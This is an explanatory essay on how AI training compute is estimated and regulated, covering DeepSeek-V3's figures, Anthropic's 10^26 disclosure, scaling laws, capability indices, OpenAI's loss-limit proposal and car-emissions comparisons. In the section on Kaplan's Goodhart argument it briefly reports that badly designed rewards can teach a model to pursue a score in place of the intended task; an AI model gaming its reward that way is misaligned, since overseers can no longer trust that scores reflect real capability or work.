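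The inputs are at least consistent with each other. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips and needed 180,000 chip-hours, or 3.7 days, per trillion tokens. For 14.8 trillion tokens, that comes to 2.664 million chip-hours and 54 days, which fits the report's "less than two months". DeepSeek also says it never rolled the model back to an earlier state, so the hours should contain little repeated work. The operation count is slightly low because it omits attention and the extra module that learned to predict a token ahead. Replacing the multiplier of 6 with Wang and colleagues' range of 5 to 8 gives 2.7 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^24 operations.

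However, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in FP8, and the same run reached only 17% of the chip's FP8 rating. Some of the work stayed in longer formats, so the fairest percentage is somewhere between the two.

DeepSeek knows its throughput, so the choice of rating changes only the utilization percentage it calculates. An outsider who knows only the chip-hours has to assume a utilization, so the choice of rating changes their estimate of training compute. The last column uses Epoch AI's typical utilization range of 30–50%.

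| H800 rating used | FLOPs at full rating | Utilization implied by the operation count | Outsider's estimate at 30–50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense BF16, 989 TFLOP/s | 9.5 × 10^24 | 35% | 2.8–4.7 × 10^24 |
| Dense FP8, 1,979 TFLOP/s | 1.9 × 10^25 | 17% | 5.7–9.5 × 10^24 |
| Sparse FP8, 3,958 TFLOP/s | 3.8 × 10^25 | 9% | 1.1–1.9 × 10^25 |

Only the top row includes DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The bottom row would put the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25, although it used about a third of that. The 30–50% range comes mostly from runs measured against BF16 ratings, so it doesn't suit an FP8 rating, even though DeepSeek trained in FP8.

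The 35% is a result of the calculation, so it can't confirm that either input is correct. But the hardware figure does set an upper limit on the compute. Putting all 671 billion parameters into the factor-of-six rule would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOPs, which is three times what the chips could have done at their full dense FP8 rating and would show that something was wrong.

### What belongs in the total

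The 2.788 million chip-hours DeepSeek reports for V3 cover only what it calls the official training. They include 119,000 hours for extending the length of text the model can handle and 5,000 hours, or 0.2% of the total, for post-training. They exclude DeepSeek's earlier research and its trial runs of different designs and data. DeepSeek also taught V3 to reason using output from one of its R1 models, a technique called distillation, and the total excludes the hours spent training R1.

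Whether a training compute figure should include fine-tuning and synthetic data generation depends on what the figure is for. Heim and Koessler quote a recital of the EU's AI Act that counts the compute for any activity meant to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. They would rather count pretraining alone. They argue that researchers fitted the scaling laws to pretraining compute, and that re-measuring a model every time someone fine-tunes it would be impractical. They also point out that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and took 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of.

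The 1% figure fits DeepSeek-V3 but has since become less accurate. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, written after GPT-5 came out in 2025, reports that post-training was becoming comparable in cost to pretraining, mainly because of reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A count of pretraining compute alone therefore leaves out a growing share of the training and of its effect on capability.

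Synthetic data can matter as much. Generating a token takes about a third as much arithmetic per active parameter as training on one. Suppose the generating model has ten times as many active parameters as the model being trained. If it generates a tenth of the training text, counting that compute raises the training total by a third. If it generates all of the text, the total more than quadruples. These figures exclude the compute used to train the generating model and to generate any text the developer discards.

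An abandoned run adds nothing to the finished model, so it is easier to leave out of a model's compute total. But developers also reuse partly trained models, and several releases can share one pretraining run. Each release's total should then include the shared run, so adding the totals together would count that run several times.

### Estimates for closed models

Epoch AI lists estimated training compute for many models and attaches a grade of confidence to each entry. These are some of them:

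| Model | Training compute (FLOPs) | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 × 10^24 | Confident |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | Likely |
| Qwen3-Max | 1.5 × 10^25 | Speculative |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10^25 | Likely |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative |

Epoch AI gives no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.8. Some entries without a figure still have a confidence grade (Claude Fable 5 is rated "Confident"), so the grade apparently describes the whole entry and isn't an error bar on the compute.

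Even estimates labeled "Confident" are worth checking. For the open model gpt-oss-120b, the estimate with that label is 4.9 × 10^24 FLOPs. The model has 5.1 billion active parameters, so by the factor-of-six rule, that figure would mean 160 trillion training tokens, about eleven times as many as DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI may have trained a small model for extraordinarily long or used a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, or the estimate may be too high. The published files confirm the parameter count but don't show which explanation is right.

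For closed models, estimates rely on leaks and on what a company could afford. Transformer cites leaked data, analysed by SemiAnalysis, that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. At 312 TFLOP/s per GPU and 30–50% utilization, that gives 1.8 × 10^25 to 3.4 × 10^25 FLOPs. GPT-4 would fall below the EU's 10^25 threshold only if utilization had been under about 16%. If the leak is accurate, outsiders can be fairly sure that GPT-4 exceeds the threshold, even though they know its compute only to within a factor of about two.

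GPT-5 is harder because there is less to go on. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOPs would have needed at least 200,000 of them. Tying up so much of the fleet for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible", he said, because OpenAI also needed chips for experiments and for serving users. (To finish in three months, 200,000 H100s would have to run at 65% of their dense BF16 rating or 33% of their FP8 rating, so You probably had FP8 in mind, or meant "at least" seriously.)

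This is a good argument that GPT-5 used less than 10^27 FLOP, but it gives little indication of how much less. A run of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP would occupy about 21,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilization. That is some 4% of the fleet You describes, and OpenAI could have used several times as much. Epoch AI believes GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Earlier GPT releases had each used more than the last, so extrapolating from them would have given a much higher figure.

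Outsiders disagree most about xAI's training compute. According to Transformer, some think xAI's largest run reached 10^27 FLOPs, while others put it closer to 10^26. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, 5.0 × 10^26 FLOPs, falls between the two. Counting xAI's chips would not resolve the disagreement, because the company's utilization of them has been low.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish disclosed a training compute figure that outsiders could compare with their estimates. The two are the first names on the 2020 paper that set out the factor-of-six rule. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stated that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train, and that many took considerably less. McCandlish said the same on social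 media and, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum discussion, clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training.

Vladimir Nesov, who takes part in that discussion, had published the guess of 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models. His revision shows how an outside estimate fits together. He works backwards from Anthropic's prices and likely profit margin to the chip time each token takes, and from that to the number of active parameters. He then assumes a number of training tokens per parameter. His old and new assumptions give:

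6 × 650 billion × (120 × 650 billion) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26

6 × 450 billion × (60 × 450 billion) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25

Nesov's compute estimate grows with the square of the parameter count because he sets the number of tokens in proportion to it. Reducing the count from 650 to 450 billion therefore halves the compute, and halving the tokens per parameter halves it again. He gets the lower count by assuming that Anthropic's chips serve users at about 40% utilization instead of 60–70%, since at a given price less efficient chips can only support a smaller model. He also now guesses that Anthropic trained in BF16 on the equivalent of 25,000 H100s, rather than in FP8 on 50,000, as he had assumed. Each change is plausible, but he chose them to fit the disclosure, so they don't help confirm it.

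The size of Nesov's original error is also uncertain. It is at least threefold for any Opus 4 model under 10^26 FLOP, and about fourfold if his new guess is right, but Anthropic's statement about 2026 did not name the models. Nesov thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are probably below 10^26, though the statement doesn't cover Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. Nor does it cover Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model whose compute Epoch AI estimated. Without figures for individual models, nobody can say how far off the public estimates were on average.

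The word "most" also allows for exceptions. Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 FLOPs without contradicting the statement, and he suspects that Opus 5.5 did too. The statement covers only released models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes three others that Anthropic had kept internal, two of which scored higher on Anthropic's capability index than any released Claude. If a released model learned from the output of a larger one, it's unclear whether Anthropic counted the compute for generating that output.

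Only Anthropic can check any of this at present. It has an interest in the result because a low number makes its researchers look efficient and supports its position on regulation, although McCandlish says that publishing the number hurts the company competitively. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to admit evaluators from several outside organizations, who would have access to internal data comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and would monitor measures such as how it allocates its compute. With that access, someone could verify the training totals if Anthropic records them by model.

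A company's spending on compute doesn't show how much compute it used to train a particular model. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At DeepSeek's valuation of $2 per chip-hour, pretraining V3 cost $5.3 million. At the same price and throughput, 10^26 FLOPs would cost about $160 million, or less than 2% of what Anthropic spent in that quarter. Compute budgets also cover serving customers, running experiments and generating data, so a company's budget could grow several times over with no change in the compute used to train any single model.

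### The legal thresholds and whom they miss

The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOPs is in force. A provider whose model exceeds it must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. In the United States, a threshold of 10^26 first appeared in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report to the government on their largest models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes a second federal use of 10^26, in the export rules known as the AI Diffusion Framework, but a month after the paper the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rules. According to 机器之心, two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use 10^26 to define frontier models.

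Both thresholds date from late 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model. If the leaked details of its training are right, GPT-4 used two to three times the compute of the EU threshold but less than the American one. The EU threshold therefore covered it, while the American one would apply only to a later generation of larger models. That generation seemed less than two years away, because training compute was growing about fourfold a year.

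Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 was still below 10^26 FLOPs in August 2025, and Anthropic says that most of its 2026 Claude models were too. McCandlish concludes that a threshold of 10^26 misses some highly capable models. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports him as saying that relying on this threshold kept an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, outside the scope of regulation. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. He believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than they do, which would leave more of its models between the two thresholds, but he has no access to their figures.

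Epoch AI's compute estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro is 3% below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and estimates of this kind are too imprecise to show which side the model is on. V4 Pro scores 149.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and GPT-5 scores 150.0, although GPT-5's estimated compute is nearly seven times as high. Under the Act, the Commission can still designate a model below the threshold on other grounds.

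A lower threshold also covers more models. In April 2025, well before Anthropic's announcement, Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The actual number may be lower if other leading developers also keep their training compute modest.

The disclosure is worse news for people who want to limit AI development by monitoring large clusters. backslashN discusses the Plan A proposal, which would make progress in training methods public on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit it. At 35% of their dense BF16 rating, about 37,000 H100s can perform 10^26 FLOPs in 90 days, and 3,700 can perform 10^25. If a frontier model needs fewer chips, inspectors would have to find more clusters. Nesov is less alarmed, arguing that the relevant figure is the compute needed for the most dangerous capabilities,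 which may first appear in models that used more compute, like Fable.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute thresholds only to decide which models deserve a closer look, so compute does not have to be an accurate measure of risk. Evaluations of each model would then determine what its developer has to do. If a threshold triggers precautions straight away, regulators should be able to lift them once tests show they are unnecessary. Other possible measures, such as capability tests or estimates of risk, are closer to what regulators care about, but they are available too late or cost too much to apply to every model. A compute threshold also spares small developers, because models that use more compute cost more to train.

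Using a compute threshold as a filter is a strong answer to the complaint that some high-compute models are harmless, because the developer of such a model only has to do some paperwork and testing. It is a weaker answer to McCandlish, who is concerned about models that never reach the second stage. Nobody evaluates models below the threshold, so it needs to be low enough that it rarely misses anything dangerous, and 10^26 seems too high for that.

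Two of Heim and Koessler's arguments also look weaker than they did in 2024. They considered the threshold hard to evade because a developer who cuts compute will generally get a weaker model. That holds if the training method stays the same. Kaplan now argues, as 机器之心 reports, that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even with no limit on the pace of its research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, but much of it goes into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

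Heim and Koessler thought the exact counting method was not critical, because compute was growing fourfold a year and a twofold error equalled only six months' growth. If developers now improve their models without using much more compute, successive models can stay close to a legal threshold for years, and a twofold error can determine which legal rules apply to all of them.

They foresaw that better methods would be a reason to lower thresholds over time, though they expected the change to be gradual. Nesov guesses that the methods Anthropic introduced in 2026 cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold. If that happened every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOPs to train today would take 10^25 in about two years, and a regulator who had just lowered the threshold to 10^25 would need to lower it again.

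## How well accurate compute and parameter counts predict capability

Even exact compute and parameter counts would predict capability well only among models built with the same methods. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. Since late 2024, developers have also raised capability through reinforcement learning, which can leave pretraining loss unchanged. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than its o3, but o3 scores about nine points higher on Epoch AI's capability index.

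### Scaling laws

DeepMind's Chinchilla study fitted this formula to the loss of a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the lowest loss any model could reach, because part of the text is impossible to predict. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the model trains on more text.

DeepMind had earlier trained a model called Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. It then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the factor-of-six rule, the two runs took similar amounts of compute, 5.0 × 10^23 and 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs. The formula gives:

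Gopher: 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.99

Chinchilla: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but a lower predicted loss, and it beat Gopher on most of the tests DeepMind ran. So even among one laboratory's models, a model with more parameters can be less capable if it was trained on less text.

Loss falls slowly as compute grows. With the exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues found, halving the loss would take about a million (2^20) times as much compute. But users care about what a model can do, and researchers need a scale for capability to compare that with compute.

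### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. Weak models all score near zero on a hard test, and strong ones all score near 100% on an easy test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks by assuming that each model has one capability, *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*:

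score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability exceeds difficulty. The researchers collected 1,324 scores from 179 models and used a program to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best. Two models can be compared even if they weren't scored on the same benchmark, as long as other models and benchmarks connect them.

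The capability scale assigns WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so the formula predicts that they will get 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. Epoch AI publishes an updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One unit on the original scale equals about 24 ECI points.

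The index is calculated without training compute, so comparing the two isn't circular. It also predicts the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Among models that the research group METR had tested this way, index scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length.

A 10-point gap at the top of the capability scale may not mean the same increase in ability as one at the bottom, and the benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning. A single score also doesn't show where a model is specialized. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better on a coding test, and worse on a test involving images, than their overall capability predicted.

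### Predictions within a family

Meta's Llama models allow a simple test of parameter counts. Epoch AI gives the first family these scores:

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 96.0 | 85.6–103.4 |
| LLaMA-13B | 99.9 | 90.0–106.3 |
| LLaMA-33B | 106.9 | 98.4–111.7 |
| LLaMA-65B | 109.7 | 101.7–114.1 |

A straight line through the three smaller models, with parameters on a logarithmic scale, rises 16.3 points per tenfold increase in size. It predicts 111.6 for the largest model, which is less than two points too high.

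The same method does worse on Llama 3.1. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions score 115.4 and 125.5, and extrapolating from them gives 133.7 for the 405-billion version. It scored 129.0, and the top of its interval is 130.8. The 8-billion model's score is uncertain by several points, so the slope may be wrong, but the 405-billion model may also have gained less from its size than the extrapolation implies. In the Llama 2 family, the 34-billion model scored a point below the 13-billion one, a difference well within the margin of error.

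Parameter counts generally predict capability best within a single model family. There, they usually rank models correctly if the sizes are far apart, and they can predict a score to within a few points.

### Across years and developers

Models of nearly the same size have improved enormously:

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 109.7 |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 113.6 |
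| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 122.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 129.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 127.4 |

Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 130.8 in 2025, roughly level with Llama 3.1 405B, a model 15 times as large released eight months earlier. Some of the improvement among models of a given size came from longer training, so a compute count would reflect part of it, while a parameter count doesn't.

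Compute comparisons can fail just as badly. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 50 times as much compute as DeepSeek V4 Pro, but V4 Pro scored slightly higher when it was released nine months later. Either estimate could be off by a factor of a few, but such errors are unlikely to explain the whole 50-fold gap.

Ho and colleagues separated the effect of compute from the effect of better methods with a second formula:

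C = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here *k* measures how much capability a developer gains from more compute with the method unchanged, and *b* measures the quality of the method. They estimated *k* from three Llama families, because the models in each share a recipe, and got an average of 0.168. At that value, ten times the compute adds 0.39 units, or about 9 ECI points. They then calculated *b* for the leading models of each period and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly saving in compute is therefore:

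e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The capability of leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year. If training compute grew fourfold a year, it contributed 0.168 × ln 4, or 0.23 units. That is a little over 40% of the gain, and even perfectly accurate compute figures would not account for the rest.

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, it falls 36-fold over two years. A developer could then match a model that takes 10^25 FLOPs today with 2.8 × 10^23. A model trained with 10^25 FLOPs in two years' time would be about 14 ECI points better than one trained with 10^25 today, roughly the gap between GPT-4o and o1. If a law keeps its compute threshold fixed, models at the threshold therefore become steadily more capable, and new models can match those the law first covered while staying below it.

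The sixfold figure is very uncertain. These are the consequences of other rates:

| Yearly saving | Basis | Compute to match today's 10^25 model in two years (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Bottom of Ho and colleagues' range | 10^25 |
| 3-fold | Earlier research on pretraining loss | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 9-fold | Their estimate for the most efficient models | 1.2 × 10^23 |
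| 50-fold | Top of their range | 4.0 × 10^21 |

Most of the spread comes from *k*. The first two Llama families gave *k* values of 0.18 and 0.20, which imply fivefold and fourfold compute savings a year. Llama 3.1 gave 0.12, which implies a twentyfold saving. A lower *k* means that extra compute appears to add less within a family, so more of the progress is attributed to methods. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to drop it.

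The competing estimates also measure different things. The 6-fold estimate follows the most capable models at each date, some of which reached that level by using a lot of compute with an inefficient method. The 9-fold estimate, which has a range of 3- to 40-fold, follows the models with the best methods, whatever their size. Studies of benchmarks can also exaggerate savings if developers train newer models more directly for the tests. Studies of pretraining loss avoid this problem but leave out gains from later training. A regulator could reasonably pick any annual rate from 3- to 9-fold, and after two years the results from the lowest and highest rates would differ by a factor of nine.

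### Which abilities a parameter count tracks

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2025) make a similar claim about parameters, which they call the "densing law". They define a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size, where effective size is the number of parameters their own reference models would need to match the model's benchmark scores. Among the best open models, density doubled about every 3.5 months, or nearly elevenfold a year.

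The ECI scores allow a very rough check. Gemma 4 31B, from April 2026, scored 142.4, while LLaMA-33B, from February 2023, scored 106.9. On the line through the first Llama family, that gain of 35.5 points would have taken about 150 times as many parameters, or 5 trillion, so capability per parameter doubled about every five months. This estimate extends the line far beyond the models it came from, so the difference between five months and 3.5 means little, but capability per parameter has risen very fast on either figure.

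Li estimates the sizes of closed models from their scores on questions about obscure facts. Between 2023 and 2026, the scores of models of a given size barely changed. In his fit, a tenfold increase in parameters adds 16 percentage points to the score, so if factual recall followed the densing law, a model of fixed size would have gained about 16 points every year, or nearly 50 over that period.

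The two findings are compatible, because most benchmarks mainly test skills rather than recall of facts. A developer can teach a small model to solve equations or fix code with better examples and more practice, and the same procedure then works on thousands of problems. An obscure date helps with only one question, and storing it takes up some of the model's capacity. A total parameter count is therefore a fair guide to how many facts a model knows, even when comparing models released several years apart, although some developers' models depart from the trend by a factor of three or more. It is a poor guide to ability in mathematics, coding and reasoning unless the models share a training recipe.

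### Pretraining loss as a common measure

Loss responds to better methods as well as to more compute, so it might track capability where compute does not. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for using loss in a post that OpenAI published on November 22, 2026, along with the losses of its models since GPT-3.5. He proposed that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not pass a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in their ability to understand and monitor their models.

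The losses are log-perplexities on OpenAI's internal code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If the logarithms are natural, the models gave the correct next token an average probability of 37% and 40%. A later OpenAI model with a loss of about 0.76, or 47%, began solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects more new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

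His main argument is that loss remains a useful measure as models improve, while benchmarks become outdated. The tests that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were of little use by GPT-4, but OpenAI has tracked loss throughout. He concedes, though, that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Researchers can therefore take a loss of 0.69 as a sign of something new without knowing what to test for.

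Pachocki lists four problems himself:

- Developers use different test text and training data, so their losses are hard to compare.
- Loss doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about.
- It misses advances outside pretraining, above all chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.
- Nobody knows the floor, the loss that a perfect predictor would still have.

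The significance of a drop in loss depends on the floor, the lowest loss any model could reach. If the floor were 0.60 on OpenAI's code, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.30, the same reduction would have removed only a quarter. Pachocki expects a small reduction in loss to improve capability more when the loss is already close to the floor.

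Losses are also hard to compare when models use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose one developer's tokenizer cuts a passage into 250 tokens and its model has a loss of 0.90 per token, for a total of 225. Another developer's tokenizer cuts the same passage into 200 longer tokens, and its model has a loss of 1.00 per token, for a total of 200. The second model predicts the passage better despite its higher loss per token. Microsoft avoided the problem by testing its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's text with the same tokenizer, and got 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who announced the result, suggested that developers may need to report loss per byte of text instead, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. The post also raises a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for the new tokenizer introduced with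 GPT-4o.

### Models whose loss and capability part

Anthropic replied on December 4. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, and he published Anthropic's own curve. But he argues that loss is a poor basis for a limit, and his best evidence comes from OpenAI's models. The table combines the figures reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* with Epoch AI's public scores. AECI is Anthropic's version of the ECI.

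| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Epoch AI's ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but ranks third on the index. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

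According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. This makes no difference in this case, because the public scores put the four models in the same order with similar gaps.

Kaplan found the same pattern in Claude. The pretraining losses of Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet hardly differ, but their AECI scores are 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz observes that the loss of OpenAI's models also changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. GPT-5.2's ECI score is 27 points higher than GPT-4's.

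Loss has since become informative again. OpenAI's loss has fallen steeply from GPT-5.3 onward, and the mathematical results came as it fell. 机器之心 reports that an internal Anthropic model from November 2026 improved sharply in both loss and AECI. This supports Pachocki's view that better pretraining brings new abilities. But both companies were also improving their later training, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from pretraining. The evidence from 2023 to 2025 is stronger, because capability changed while loss stayed nearly constant, which shows that steady loss doesn't imply steady capability.

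Kaplan also cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. A developer facing a limit on loss would want its loss to look high. It could, for instance, keep text resembling the test out of pretraining and add it later, or stop pretraining just short of the limit and use the remaining compute for reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers the shift to reinforcement learning a danger in itself, because badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue a score instead of the intended task.

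The two companies each measured loss on their own data, so readers can compare the shapes of the published curves but not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Reinforcement learning starts after pretraining ends, so it can raise capability without changing the pretraining loss. It also trains a model to reason at length before answering, which takes extra compute with every answer.

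Models with the same parameter count can differ in capability depending on whether they reason before answering. Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B in July 2025, both with 235 billion parameters. The version that answers directly scores 139.0 on the ECI and the version that reasons first scores 144.8, and their intervals do not overlap. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3, with the same parameter count, and R1 scores 139.7 compared with V3's 133.1.

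OpenAI's o1 scored about 14 points higher than GPT-4o. At Ho and colleagues' value of *k*, achieving that gain through compute alone would have required roughly 30 times as much compute. This estimate is only a rough guide because it uses a slope from Meta's models, but it explains how GPT-5 could beat GPT-4.5 by 12 points while using less pretraining compute. Epoch AI finds that, across the industry, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for the best models without reasoning.

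Including reinforcement learning in the training total would make compute a somewhat better measure of capability, but the total would still leave out the compute used to generate answers. A model with 22 billion active parameters uses about 2.2 × 10^13 FLOPs to write 500 tokens. If it first reasons for 20,000 tokens, it uses about 40 times as much, though its training compute is the same. Benchmark scores depend on how much a model reasons, which is why Ho and colleagues list some models with their reasoning token limit, such as "Claude Opus 4 (16K thinking)".

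Using still more compute on each answer seems to bring smaller gains. OpenAI's "Pro" models do this, but GPT-5 Pro scores only 0.3 points above GPT-5, and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 3.0 points above GPT-5.5. These gaps are within the margins of error, although every Pro version in Epoch AI's list scores higher than its standard counterpart.

### Compute and the acceleration of 2026

In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on about eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data. Since October 2025, Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Mowshowitz's post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR was confident that the faster growth was not due to "an acceleration in the scaling of training compute". METR attributed most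 of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though with considerable uncertainty.

METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute as the reason Anthropic's progress sped up. Compute could have kept growing at its old pace and contributed as much as ever to each year's progress. But a forecast of Anthropic's capability based on its training compute would have missed the speed-up, even with the exact figures.

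Ho and colleagues' formula gives an implausible answer here. Suppose Anthropic had been gaining 0.55 units a year, of which growing compute supplied 0.23. If that annual gain rose 1.9-fold while compute's contribution stayed the same, better methods would have to supply 0.81 units, which would mean cutting the compute needed for a given capability more than a hundredfold each year. More likely, the slope from Meta's older models doesn't suit models that depend so heavily on reinforcement learning, or the index exaggerates the recent gains.

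METR gives some reasons to suspect that the growth is exaggerated. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of the report, AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster. METR also warns that AECI has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects. Readers can't settle the matter themselves because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

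Anthropic's statements support the view that the compute used in a single training run has become a weaker guide to capability. Sam McCandlish attributes many recent gains to better algorithms and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much (reported in IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*). This fits the company's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train.

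Yet McCandlish also stresses that compute remains an important foundation of AI research, IT之家 reports. Researchers need compute to find better methods. They try many ideas in small experiments and use only the best in a large run. A company with ten times the compute for experiments can test far more ideas and use what it learns to improve its next model, but the experiments aren't counted in that model's training compute. A company's total research compute might therefore predict its progress better than the size of any one run. METR saw figures at Anthropic that would help to test this, but could not publish them.

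## Rated and measured values in cars, disk drives, supercomputers and broadband

In some other industries, people have compared ratings with measurements for decades, sometimes on millions of units, and the gaps vary widely. Most large US broadband companies deliver about the speed they advertise. European petrol and diesel cars emit about a fifth more CO2 than rated, while plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted six times their rated amount. Customers replace disk drives several times as often as the data sheets imply. The fastest supercomputer reaches 80% of its theoretical peak on one benchmark and 0.8% on another.

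### Petrol and diesel cars in Europe

Before a new car model goes on sale in the European Union, it runs through a fixed driving schedule in a laboratory. This test gives an official CO2 value in grams per kilometre, which is proportional to fuel use. Buyers rely on it, some governments base car taxes on it, and since 2009 the EU has limited the average official value of each manufacturer's new cars.

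The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, has compared cars' official CO2 values with drivers' own records for over a decade. *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) updates the comparison with data from Spritmonitor, a German website where drivers log their fuel and mileage. Cars registered in 2001 emitted 4% more CO2 than their official values, and cars registered in 2016 emitted about 37% more. *Discrepancy between official fuel consumption figures and the real world* (Aistrop, 2017) gives the ICCT's estimate at the time as 42%. The difference may arise because Spritmonitor's users mostly drive private cars, and company cars tend to exceed their official values by more.

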